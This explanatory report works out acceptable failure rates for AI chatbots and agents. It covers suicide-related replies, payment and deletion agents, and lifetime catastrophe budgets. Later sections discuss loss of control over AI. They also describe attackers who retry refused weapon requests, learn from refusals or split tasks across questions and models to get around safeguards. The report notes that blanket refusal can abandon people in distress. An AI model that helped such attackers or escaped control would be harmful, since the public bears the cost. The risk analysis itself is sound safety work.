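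ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) wrongly treats the 91% as a 9% failure rate in ordinary use. It reports that ChatGPT is trained to direct people to crisis helplines but that OpenAI "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time." For the reference deployment, this reading would mean 180,000 bad replies a day to people with suicidal thoughts. Applying the 9% to all 4 billion messages would give 360 million failures a day, which is 180 times the number of suicide-related messages.

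The tests cannot support either calculation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for OpenAI's newest flagship model.

Choosing cases that the old model got wrong can also exaggerate an improvement, because the old model is bound to score badly on them. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate on the test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in live conversations. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the test and an estimated 80% or so in live conversations. The figures for suicide were close, at 61% on the test and an estimated 65% in live conversations.

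Difficult tests can still help to estimate c if the operator knows how common such difficult cases are. Suppose that 5% of suicide-related messages are as hard as the test cases and fail 9% of the time, and that the other 95% fail once in 1,000. Then:

c = 0.05 × 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.0055

That is about 0.55%, or 11,000 failures a day. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the 5% figure, which an operator has to estimate by sampling real conversations because a test cannot measure it.

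### Choosing the at-risk group

At-risk traffic can be defined by topic, but a broad topic includes many harmless conversations, which dilute the failure rate. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. In the reference deployment, that would be about 1.1 billion messages a day. If the chatbot gave 4,000 dangerous drug doses a day, the rate within practical advice would be 1 in 280,000. If only 4 million of those messages asked about doses, the rate among them would be 1 in 1,000, a much better measure of the danger of asking.

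Some risky messages look harmless on their own. In the self-harm and violence conversations that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, typically no single message revealed the user's intent, though the whole conversation could. A request for help writing a letter to family is ordinary unless the user wrote about suicide an hour earlier. An operator that classifies messages one at a time will leave that request out of the at-risk group. The operator could instead include every message in a conversation once any part of it raises concern, which increases s and probably reduces c.

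Age is another useful division. Platformer's newsletter, *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, cites a figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers thoughts over a whole year, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's weekly 0.15%, but it suggests that young adults make up a large part of the at-risk traffic. OpenAI tests its models separately on cases involving users under 18. Usage also varies greatly among teenagers, which the average hides. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that less than 2% chat for more than three hours without stopping.

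Long sessions are a risk in themselves, because the quality of a chatbot's reply to the same message can depend on how long the person has been talking to it. In 2025, OpenAI listed long conversations among the situations in which its safeguards needed strengthening, and in February 2026 it announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Language matters for similar reasons. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models trained mostly on English made more errors, and were less safe, in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. Suppose that 2% of suicide-related messages are in such languages, and that the chatbot answers 10% of them badly, compared with 0.8% of the rest. The overall failure rate is still about 1%, but about a fifth of the failures are in those languages.

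Agent conversations are often best separated by what the user has allowed the agent to do. An assistant that can only read a calendar cannot delete it, so counting its actions would make the rate of wrongful deletions look lower. OpenAI tests agents separately from chats connected to outside services, and grades both the model's actions and its final reply.

People who rephrase a refused request until it works don't fit any of these groups, because they adapt their messages to the safeguards and their success rate depends on how persistent they are.

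### Groups too small to measure

Dividing the conversations further makes the rates more informative but harder to estimate. The reference deployment has plenty of risky messages, but someone has to grade the replies to them. For OpenAI's update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

If 1% of replies are bad, a sample of 1,800 contains about 18 failures, enough to estimate c at roughly 0.6% to 1.6% if the grading is accurate. Dividing the sample by three topics, ten languages and three conversation lengths leaves 90 groups of 20 replies. A group with a true failure rate of 1% would show no failures 82% of the time. A group with a true rate of 10% would show none 12% of the time, so the operator could mistake that group for one of the safest.

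In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), software reliability researcher Xingyu Zhao suggests "partial pooling" for this problem, which combines a small group's own results with those of all groups. Suppose 2 of 20 Burmese replies are bad and the overall rate is 1%. An operator might add 80 hypothetical replies that fail at the overall rate, which contribute 0.8 failures. The estimate for Burmese becomes 2.8 / 100, or 2.8%, instead of 10%.

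Pooling keeps an operator from overreacting to one or two bad replies. But if Burmese speakers get bad replies 10% of the time, the pooled estimate is less than a third of the true rate. A safer approach is to grade far more Burmese replies than their share of traffic would justify, then weight them by their actual share when calculating the overall rate. Where this is impossible, Zhao accepts that the operator may only be able to report a cautious upper limit, or may have to say that the evidence doesn't support any claim.

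### Errors in finding risky messages

Nobody can read 4 billion messages a day, so operators use automatic classifiers to find the risky ones. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company does not state how accurate its own classifier is.

Suppose 2 million messages a day are about suicide. A classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It flags 1.6 million real cases and 2 million false ones, for a total of 3.6 million, so the operator would calculate s as 0.09% instead of 0.05%.

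If the chatbot answers 1% of the real cases badly and handles the false alarms well, the operator finds 16,000 failures among the 3.6 million messages. The measured c is 0.44%, less than half the true rate. The false alarms raise s and lower c by the same factor, so the two effects cancel when s and c are multiplied, and p is 4 in a million. The true value is 5 in a million, and the difference comes entirely from the 400,000 messages that the classifier missed.

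The gap could be much larger. The chatbot probably also misses the warning signs in messages that the classifier misses. If it answers 5% of those messages badly, they add 20,000 failures a day, and the true total is 36,000, more than twice what the operator found. Checking for missed messages is slow because only about one unflagged message in 10,000 would be a real case. An operator with limited time should still spend some of it on this check, because missed cases leave failures out of the count, while false alarms waste graders' effort.

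### When the same people meet most of the failures

Bad replies can be spread across many users or concentrated on a few at the same c. If c is 1%, the reference chatbot gives 140,000 bad replies a week to messages about suicide. If those messages come evenly from the 1.8 million people who show explicit signs, each person sends about 8 a week. Random failures would then give about one person in 13 at least one bad reply each week. But the same total could come from 18,000 people who get only bad replies, while everyone else gets none.

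Concentrated failures are probably more dangerous. Someone who gets one bad reply among seven good ones may notice the contradiction, but someone who gets the same bad advice eight times may come to believe it. The harm probability h is then higher for the 18,000, and expected deaths can rise with no change in p or c. An operator can check its logs for this pattern by counting the people who get two or more bad replies in a week. Random failures would produce about 5,200 such people, so a count several times larger would show that failures are concentrated among some users.

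Zhao argues that reliability always depends on the user. Two people running identical software can have different chances of failure because one more often does the thing that triggers a fault. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for what a person does with a system and how often. In one study Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user would get right answers about 87% of the time if nine in ten of their questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, and about 59% of the time if the proportions were reversed.

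Wording can matter as much as subject. Zhao also cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning altered the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an older and smaller model, by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment did not measure how often people use the bad formats. Still, a person who habitually writes in a way the model handles badly would have the same problem across conversations.

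Setting a required rate for each of 1.2 billion people would be impractical, and privacy rules limit how closely an operator can study any one of them. An operator could still apply the idea to groups, by requiring the chatbot to meet the limit for Swahili speakers, teenagers and people in very long conversations as well as on average. Zhao presents a research agenda and has not tested the whole method on a deployed system.

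### Reading a published failure rate

A company that publishes a failure rate has chosen what to divide by, and a reader can check that choice with a few questions.

- What is in the denominator? OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users, its 0.05% is a share of messages, and the 9% is a share of difficult test conversations. A rate over all traffic means little for a rare danger unless the company also gives s.
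- Who was left out? Some of OpenAI's usage data excludes people under 18, and the company did not specify whether its mental-health shares include them. Tests on new accounts can also leave out people with a long history. When the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teen version, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts to parents, the Indian Express reports. OpenAI replied that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work.
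- Has the mix of traffic changed? Rijo reports that writing fell from 34% to 21% of requests in a little over two years. Suppose practical advice fails 10 times in a million and everything else once. If practical advice grows from 20% to 28% of traffic, the average rises from 2.8 to 3.5 in a million, though the chatbot is no worse at anything. Rapid growth in harmless requests would make it appear to improve.
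- Has the measurement changed? OpenAI warns that its later estimates may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because it keeps revising its definitions and methods. It says much the same about the test scores in its system cards.
- Do the share and the volume have the same date? In August 2026, NPR multiplied the share of 0.15% from October 2025 by a newer count of 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. The figures for the reference deployment combine old shares with new volume in the same way. If people who joined in 2026 mention suicide half as often as earlier users did, the true numbers are lower, and if people now confide in chatbots more readily, they are higher.

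## Calculating the required rate for an everyday harm

The public figures, including the old shares, are good enough to calculate the highest rate at which the reference chatbot may mishandle messages from people at risk of suicide. A failure is a reply that encourages self-harm, gives information about methods or discourages the user from seeking help. An incident is a death, or an injury that needs hospital treatment, that would not have happened without the reply.

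Carmakers already calculate limits this way. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They multiply the rate of a dangerous situation by the chances that the car mishandles it, that a collision follows and that the collision injures someone. Then they set the allowed injury rate and solve for the allowed chance of mishandling. In their illustrative figures, manual driving results in 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, and the automated car's rate has to be lower by a safety factor.

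Suppose the factor is 3, which allows 5 such injuries in 100 million hours. Suppose also that another car cuts in once every ten hours, half of the mishandled cut-ins end in a collision, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. If cut-ins were the only danger, the car could mishandle 1 in 100,000 of them. In the chatbot calculation, suicide-related messages take the place of cut-ins, and h corresponds to the combined chance of collision and injury.

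### Inputs and result

| Input | Value | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, messages a year | 1.46 trillion | Estimated | July 2025 message count, scaled by growth in users |
| s, suicide-related share | 0.05% | Estimated | OpenAI's analysis of its traffic, October 2025 |
| h, chance that a failure causes a serious incident | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed | No published measurement |
| T, serious incidents a year | 1 | Chosen | A judgement about tolerable harm |

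None of the four values is a direct measurement, though the operator could measure N in its own logs. OpenAI warns that its estimates of s "may change materially". They may also be too low, because some warning signs appear only across several messages.

The calculation takes four steps:

1. At-risk messages a year: 1.46 trillion × 0.0005 = 730 million
2. Failures allowed a year: 1 / 0.001 = 1,000
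3. Conditional failure rate: c = 1,000 / 730 million, or about 1.4 in a million (1 in 730,000)
4. Average failure rate: p = 1,000 / 1.46 trillion, or about 7 in 10 billion (1 in 1.46 billion)

To meet the target, the chatbot must therefore mishandle fewer than three of the 2 million suicide-related messages it receives each day. OpenAI has not published the real failure rate, but if it were 1%, the reference chatbot would cause 7,300 serious incidents a year. Reducing that to the target would take eight or nine further cuts of 65% each, the reduction OpenAI estimated for its 2025 changes.

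Using times instead of rates gives the same answer. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by the shortest acceptable average time between accidents. The reference chatbot receives a suicide-related message every 0.043 seconds and is allowed one incident every 31.5 million seconds. The allowed chance of an incident per message is therefore 1.4 in a billion, and dividing it by h gives 1.4 in a million.

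### Changing one input at a time

| T (incidents a year) | h | Failures allowed a year | Conditional rate c | Average rate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 1.46 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 14.6 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 14.6 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 146,000 |

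The two middle rows give the same target for different reasons. With T at 100, the operator openly accepts 100 deaths or serious injuries a year. With h at 1 in 100,000, it claims there will be only one. If that claim is wrong and h is really 1 in 1,000, the chatbot will cause 100 incidents a year while meeting its target.

Doubling N, s or h halves the conditional rate c, so their relative importance depends on how wrong each estimate could be. If the true volume is anywhere from 3 to 6.5 billion messages a day, c ranges only from 1 in 550,000 to 1 in 1.2 million. An error in h could easily change c a hundredfold. An error in s changes c but not p, because p = T / (N × h) does not contain s.

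### Combining the uncertainties

Suppose the operator knows N to within a factor of 1.5, s to within a factor of 3 and h to within a factor of 10. "Within a factor of 10" here means a 90% chance that the truth lies between a tenth of the estimate and ten times the estimate. If all three errors went the wrong way by the full amount, they would multiply to 45, and c would have to be 1 in 33 million. But independent errors rarely all reach their limits together. Since the formula multiplies its inputs, the usual method takes the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares and takes the square root:

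combined factor = exp(√(ln² 1.5 + ln² 3 + ln² 10)) = exp(√(0.16 + 1.21 + 5.30)) ≈ 13

The required conditional rate is therefore between about 0.1 and 20 per million, with a central value of 1.4 per million.

About 80% of the sum under the square root comes from h. Knowing N exactly would lower the combined factor only from 13.2 to 12.8, and knowing s exactly would lower it to about 10, but narrowing h to a factor of 3 would lower it to 5. An operator with a limited research budget should therefore spend most of it on finding out what people do after a bad reply. Werling and colleagues similarly use sensitivity analysis to decide whether to collect more data or improve the car. More data can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, the kind all three inputs have here, but it cannot remove the chance variation in how many incidents happen in a given year.

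The square-root method assumes that the errors are unrelated, but some of these are probably linked. If OpenAI's method for finding suicide-related messages also picks up mild remarks, s is too high, but failures on mild remarks do less harm, so h falls. The two errors then partly cancel, which makes the factor of 13 too wide.

Other links make the target too lenient. Werling and colleagues warn that a simple chain of probabilities can be inaccurate when several of them depend on the same thing. Suppose a tenth of suicide-related messages come in very long conversations, where the chatbot is ten times as likely to fail and each failure is ten times as likely to cause harm. An operator that averaged each probability over all messages and multiplied the averages would predict only about a third of the actual incidents. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting such a case into narrower ones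 or using cautious estimates, so the operator could calculate a separate rate for long conversations.

### Central value or cautious end

An operator that aims for the central value, 1 in 730,000, has an even chance of causing more than one incident a year on average. The expected number is also above one, because underestimating h adds more incidents than overestimating it by the same factor removes. If h is a tenth of the estimate, the chatbot causes 0.9 fewer incidents a year, but if h is ten times the estimate, it causes 9 more. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected number is 3.4 a year.

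| Target for c | Chance that the true average exceeds 1 incident a year | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 730,000 (central value) | 50% | 3.4 |
| 1 in 2.5 million | 22% | 1 |
| 1 in 9.7 million (cautious end) | 5% | 0.26 |

An operator that will accept only one incident a year needs a target at least as strict as the middle row's. For deaths, the cautious end is the better starting point, because the operator can relax the target later if research shows that h is low, but it cannot undo a death. BMW's safety factor serves a similar purpose.

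The easiest way to reach 1 in 10 million may be for the chatbot to refuse to talk about suicide at all, which can also harm users. An operator should therefore count replies that abandon someone in distress as failures. If the harm is a wrong refund that the company can repay, the rate in the middle row is low enough.

### Sharing one limit among many failures

The calculation so far gave suicide-related replies the whole limit of one incident a year. If the chatbot has 20 types of dangerous failure and the operator calculates a rate for each with T = 1, together they can cause 20 incidents a year even though every type meets its target.

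Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, found the same weakness in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics. It lets engineers pass one safety goal, with its rating, down to thousands of software parts without checking what the parts' failures add up to. They propose instead a yearly or hourly limit for each severity class, which must cover all types of incident in that class combined. One type can count toward more than one limit. In their invented example, 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, so these collisions count toward both limits.

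The chatbot's operator might divide its one serious incident a year like this, using an assumed h of 1 in 1,000 throughout:

| Failure type | At-risk messages a year | Share of T | Required conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies about suicide | 730 million | 0.5 | 1 in 1.46 million |
| Replies to signs of psychosis or mania | 146 million | 0.1 | 1 in 1.46 million |
| Drug doses (assumed 4 million messages a day) | 1.46 billion | 0.3 | 1 in 4.9 million |
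| Everything else | Unknown | 0.1 | Held in reserve |

The last row follows Warg and colleagues' principle that every conceivable incident should belong to exactly one type. Without it, a danger nobody had listed would have no share of the limit. The principle also means an injury to someone who shows signs of both psychosis and suicidal intent counts only once.

The operator could choose other shares. It could require one rate of 1 in 2.6 million for all three known types, which would also keep them within 0.9 incidents a year, or it could look for the cheapest split. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes this as an optimisation problem, in which engineers divide a target among subsystems to keep the total risk within its limit at the lowest cost. If wrong doses are cheap to prevent because the chatbot can look them up in a reference book, the operator should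 set a stricter rate for them and leave more of the limit for conversations about suicide.

The easiest way to divide the permitted harm among groups of people can be unfair. Warg and colleagues say it would hardly be acceptable for a self-driving car to stay within its limit on deaths if everyone it killed was a child merely because children are harder to avoid hitting. A chatbot could likewise stay within a limit of one incident a year while nearly all its victims were teenagers.

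Some dangers are too small to need a share of the allowed harm. To find them, Werling and colleagues suggest assuming that the system fails every time and checking how much harm results. If a chatbot receives a million messages a year about a minor hazard, and one bad answer in a billion causes an injury, then answering every message badly would cause 0.001 injuries a year. The operator can then concentrate on the other dangers.

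A company with several products has to divide the limit again, and so does a country with several AI companies. Splitting the limit equally favours small companies. Suppose the operator of the reference chatbot and a rival with 400 million messages a day each get half an incident a year. The rival may then fail ten times as often per message, so a user would be safer with the larger company. Dividing the limit by traffic gives everyone the same rate, but someone has to know every company's traffic.

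### An agent that pays invoices and deletes files

Everything changes when exposures are few, h is high and the loss is money. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers and clear out old files, and accepts $50,000 a year in losses from the agent's mistakes. With L for the average loss per incident, and T now in dollars, the formula becomes:

required rate = T / (N × h × L)

Every input in this table is an assumption.

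| | Payments | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year (N) | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an error causes a lasting loss (h) | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Average lasting loss (L) | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Loss accepted a year (T) | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Errors allowed a year | 30 | 8 |
| Required rate | 1 in 667 | 1 in 1,250 |

An error by this agent is hundreds of times more likely to do harm than a bad reply from the chatbot. Its required rates are still hundreds of times looser, because it acts 30,000 times a year instead of 730 million and the company is risking money instead of lives. A single rate for all its actions would be a mistake, because a wrong deletion costs two and a half times as much on average as a wrong payment. The stakes vary more widely across agents, whose uses range from email triage to cyber espionage, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*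 (2026).

L should include only the damage the failure causes, not the value of the task the agent failed to complete. Abbas and colleagues count that value separately, as a benefit not delivered. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the lost money belongs in L, but the staff time the agent was supposed to save does not.

A low expected loss can also include a small chance of a ruinous one. Suppose one of the 20,000 invoices is for $2 million. At 1 error in 667 payments, it adds only about $750 a year to the expected loss, but the company might not survive losing $2 million. Abbas and colleagues allow a hard limit on the probability of a failure even when the failure has been given a dollar value. The company could also require a person to approve any payment above $50,000, which would remove that invoice from the agent's exposures.

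Limits on single actions do not cap the total amount at risk when many agents act at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each spend up to $50,000 per order, for a company willing to put $250,000 a day at risk. When a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy, every order passed its own check, but the amount the company could not recover averaged 2.4 times its daily limit. With 1,000 agents, it averaged 48 times the limit.

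A shared account that reserved money for the likely loss before each order kept every simulated run within the limit, but it let through only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted. It reserved 52% of each order's value, a loss that only one order in 20 would exceed. The average loss was 25%, so about half the limit went unused. An operator that plans for the cautious end of h gives up useful work in the same way.

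A dollar limit also means little without knowing the size of the business. In the experiments of *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a budget of 500 covered about as much as any budget could for an agent that issued refunds, but was trivial for one that worked on databases. To compare the two, the paper divides each budget by the reserve needed to carry out every proposed action. A similar calculation works for the invoice agent. If every payment went wrong, the company would lose $20 million after recoveries. The $30,000 limit is 0.15% of that, which equals the required rate of 1 in 667.

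### Errors that loosen the target

An operator can easily count a safeguard twice. Suppose an operator estimates h from incidents on a service that already shows a helpline number beside every reply about suicide. Any lives the helpline saves have already lowered h. If the operator then halves h to account for the helpline, the target loosens from 1 in 730,000 to 1 in 365,000, and the chatbot causes two incidents a year instead of one. A company makes the same mistake with the invoice agent if it subtracts recovered money from L and also leaves recovered payments out of h.

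Mixing time periods causes a larger error. The chatbot receives 2 million suicide-related messages a day. Dividing a yearly limit of one incident by this daily number gives 1 / (2 million × 0.001), or one failure in 2,000, and a chatbot that met this target would cause 365 incidents a year. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* calculates risk using frequencies instead of probabilities, partly because this allows the same treatment of equipment that works continuously and equipment that acts only on demand. Writing "per year" beside N and T in every line of the calculation catches most of these errors.

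An operator can also set T after seeing how the system performs. If tests show one failure in 10,000 suicide-related messages, the chatbot causes about 73 incidents a year, and a limit of 100 looks reasonable because the system already meets it. An operator that changes T after testing should publish the old limit beside the new one, with a reason that doesn't depend on the test result.

A subtler error is to treat s as something the chatbot cannot change. Warg and colleagues object to fixed exposure figures for self-driving cars because a car that keeps its distance has fewer emergencies. Similarly, a chatbot that persuades distressed people to call a friend may receive fewer suicide-related messages from them afterwards, while one that keeps them talking all night will receive more. If longer conversations doubled s to 0.1% and the conditional failure rate c stayed the same, the chatbot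 would cause two incidents a year instead of one, and an operator that tracked only c would not notice the increase.

Rounding h down from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 allows ten times as many failures, yet few people will challenge an operator that does so on the grounds that most users ignore bad advice. Recorded incidents do not justify the lower value, because they leave out unreported harm. Until there is better evidence, the operator should keep the higher value and show what the target would be under the lower one.

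## Setting a lifetime limit for catastrophic harm

An operator that allows one serious injury a year can count the injuries and tighten its target when there are too many. That doesn't work for a catastrophe that happens only once. If a chatbot helped someone release a virus that killed a billion people, or if people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems, no later improvement could make up for the harm. The limit therefore has to apply to the chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

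A *lifetime failure budget* is the total probability of a catastrophe that people accept over the whole time they use a technology. It needs a definition of catastrophe, which could be one of the severity thresholds that companies and laws already use. It also suits events that could happen more than once, such as a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people, because an operator could learn from experience how often they happen only after people had died.

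### From 30 years to one year

Suppose people accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over 30 years. To turn this into a yearly limit, let λ be the yearly rate of catastrophe and divide each year into n short periods, each with a chance of λ / n. The chance of getting through every period is (1 − λ / n) multiplied by itself n × years times, which approaches exp(−λ × years) as the periods get shorter. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the rest:

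P = 1 − exp(−λ × years)

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a 1% monthly rate, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and makes P about 11%. If the rate changes over time, the sum of the rates, which economists call the cumulative hazard, replaces λ × years.

For a 1% chance over 30 years, λ is −ln(0.99) / 30, or about 1 in 3,000 a year. If five developers share this equally, and each divides its share equally among four kinds of catastrophe, such as pandemics, chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each developer's yearly limit for each kind is 0.000335 / 20, or about 1.7 in 100,000. The equal split is arbitrary, as is the JAA's figure of 100 failure conditions.

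The 1% is also only an example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). On that estimate, the risk from AI is 10 to 22 times the budget. Other forecasts are much lower. In a forecasting tournament used by *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people with strong forecasting records put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and subject experts put it at 6%. Spread over 78 years, the lower figure is about 1 in 7,800 a year from all causes. If the catastrophe is extinction, a budget of 1 in 3,000 a year would allow AI alone more than twice that risk.

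When some people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, Kent (2003) argued for a much stricter limit in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. To be consistent with radiation safety policy, Kent argued, the risk had to be at most about 1 in 10^15 a year, even if future generations' lives counted for nothing. Expected deaths show why the limits differ so much. A 1 in 3,000 yearly chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent to 2.7 million deaths a year, while Kent's limit is equivalent to 8 deaths in a million years. No AI developer could show that it meets Kent's limit, so applying that limit to AI would amount to a ban.

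### Why a constant risk uses up any budget

A yearly risk that never falls will exceed any lifetime budget if people keep using the technology for long enough. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 3% after 30 years and 9.5% after a century. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the sum of the yearly risks never exceeds 0.2%.

| Yearly risk, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Chance within 30 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
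|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.0% | 9.5% | Certain |
| Falls by 1% a year | 2.6% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 0.95% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Halves every year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If a risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, the cumulative hazard is the first year's risk divided by that fraction. If a technology's annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000, it therefore has to fall by about 10% every year for the cumulative hazard to stay within a 1% limit indefinitely.

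The budget also needs a fixed end date. If a regulator announced each January that it would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next 30 years, it would in effect allow a 1 in 3,000 chance each year indefinitely, which adds up to 3.3% in a century and 28% in a thousand years.

Much of the literature on existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, uses the same arithmetic. Some writers describe the present as a "time of perils", in which new technology creates a high risk that later falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives this period an annual "peril rate" that applies only during it. Humanity's long-term prospects then depend on how high the rate is and how soon the period ends. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction rises with economic growth unless someone acts to reduce it. In one version, steady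 growth adds the same amount to the annual risk each year. If that amount were 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction would be about 4.5% within 30 years and 40% within a century.

Safety research produces knowledge that protects every later model, but nobody knows how productive that research is. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed until it outperforms top human experts has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a developer first used its computing power for safety research and then resumed development at the original pace, the chance would fall to 8%, even if the research were only just productive enough for the plan to work. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, even the slower plan carries eight times the risk that a 1% lifetime limit would allow.

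### Counting attempts instead of messages

Dividing the limit of 1.7 in 100,000 a year by the reference chatbot's 1.46 trillion messages a year gives a limit of about 1 in 10^17 per message. At that rate and its current volume, the chatbot would cause one catastrophe about every 60,000 years on average.

The permitted rate per message would be of little use even if someone could measure it. If people asked for twice as many recipes, the rate would halve, although the danger had not changed. A person planning an attack would also need many replies over weeks, so no single message would cause the catastrophe. At rates this small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation matters more than the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the operator has overlooked something and the true rate is 1 in a trillion. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10^15 to the expected rate, almost 90 times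 the target.

For deliberate misuse, serious attempts are a better unit. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups a year make a determined effort to get a developer's models to help them carry out a biological attack. An attempt succeeds if a model gives them the help they need, and 1% of successes end in catastrophe. The other 99% fail because the attackers give up, make mistakes in the laboratory or attract the attention of the police. The formula is the same as for everyday harms, with attempts as the exposures:

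required rate per attempt = 0.0000168 / (1,000 × 0.01) = 1.7 in a million

The models can therefore give in to at most about one attempt in 600,000. This rate is still very low, but developers can picture what it measures and work on it, and the number of recipe requests doesn't affect it.

The 1,000 attempts a year and the 1% are both guesses. With 100 attempts a year, the permitted rate would be ten times higher. The 1% depends on who is trying. Few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial finished the core tasks, and a trained team would be much more likely to succeed, so a developer should estimate this figure separately for novices and experts.

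Counting attempts doesn't work for loss of control over AI, which can happen without any outsider attempting to cause it. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard, the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates over time, and step hazard, the danger of developing a more capable model, which accumulates with progress. If a developer's current models carry a risk of 4 in a million each year, and each new model adds another 4 in a million, then releasing three new models a year brings the yearly total to 16 in a million. That is just within the limit of 1.7 in 100,000 (17 in a million), and a fourth model would exceed it. Releasing the same models over twice as many years would double the total state hazard but leave the total step hazard unchanged.

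Small risks from individual releases can use up a budget in the same way. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that raises the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by 0.01 percentage points. If every such weapon caused a catastrophe, 100 of these releases would use up the whole 1% budget.

### Attackers who keep trying

A refused attacker can ask again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

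1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, this is close to k × p. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries is therefore about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as someone who tries once, so the limit of 1.7 in a million per attempt tightens to about 1.7 in a billion per try. If each try had a one-in-a-million chance of success, 0.1% of these attackers would succeed, about 600 times the permitted share.

Developers can limit the number of tries, k, as well as the failure rate per try, p. If a company closes an account after 10 refused requests for help with a weapon, the permitted rate per try rises to 1.7 in 10 million. An attacker who opens 100 accounts gets 1,000 tries again, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

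Tries are independent only if each one is a fresh draw with the same chance of success. This is roughly true when someone repeatedly sends the same prompt to a model that chooses its words partly at random, as Jones and colleagues did, but less true in other situations.

An attacker's tries can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that one attacker in a million knows a phrasing that always works, and nothing works for anyone else. The average success rate per try is then 1 in a million, and so is the share of attackers who ever succeed, however often each one tries. For 1,000 tries per attacker, the formula would give a share of 0.1%, which is 1,000 times too high.

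Attackers can also learn from refusals. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1 in a billion and is multiplied by 1.01 with every try, as the attacker discovers which words trigger a refusal. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is then about 0.2%, roughly 2,000 times what the formula predicts from the first try. A developer that measures only how often a model fails on the first request would badly underestimate this attacker's chance of success.

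Some attackers never repeat a request. They might divide the task into harmless-looking questions, or put some of the questions to a rival's model. The attacker could then get the help even if each reply met the safety requirement. It is therefore safer to set the limit per attempt, counting everything one attacker does over weeks, and to calculate a rate per try only where the tries repeat the same request.

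### Models that try to estimate the risk

The number of attempts, their chance of success and the resulting harm all have to be estimated. The most detailed public method comes from Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, who use six steps. They choose scenarios, break each into the events that lead to harm, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose measurements of what a model can do, such as its score on a hacking test, ask experts how the risk would change at each score, and combine the answers in a simulation.

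Choosing the scenarios already involves a lot of judgement. For cyberattacks, the team's categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations, which it narrows to a small set that seems plausible and representative. Within a scenario, the probabilities of necessary steps are multiplied, as in the chain from a bad answer to an injury. Where an attacker has alternatives, the formula for retries applies instead. If a criminal group has a 20% chance of breaking into a company with a fake email and a 10% chance of doing it through a software flaw, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, so a model that included only one route would understate the danger.

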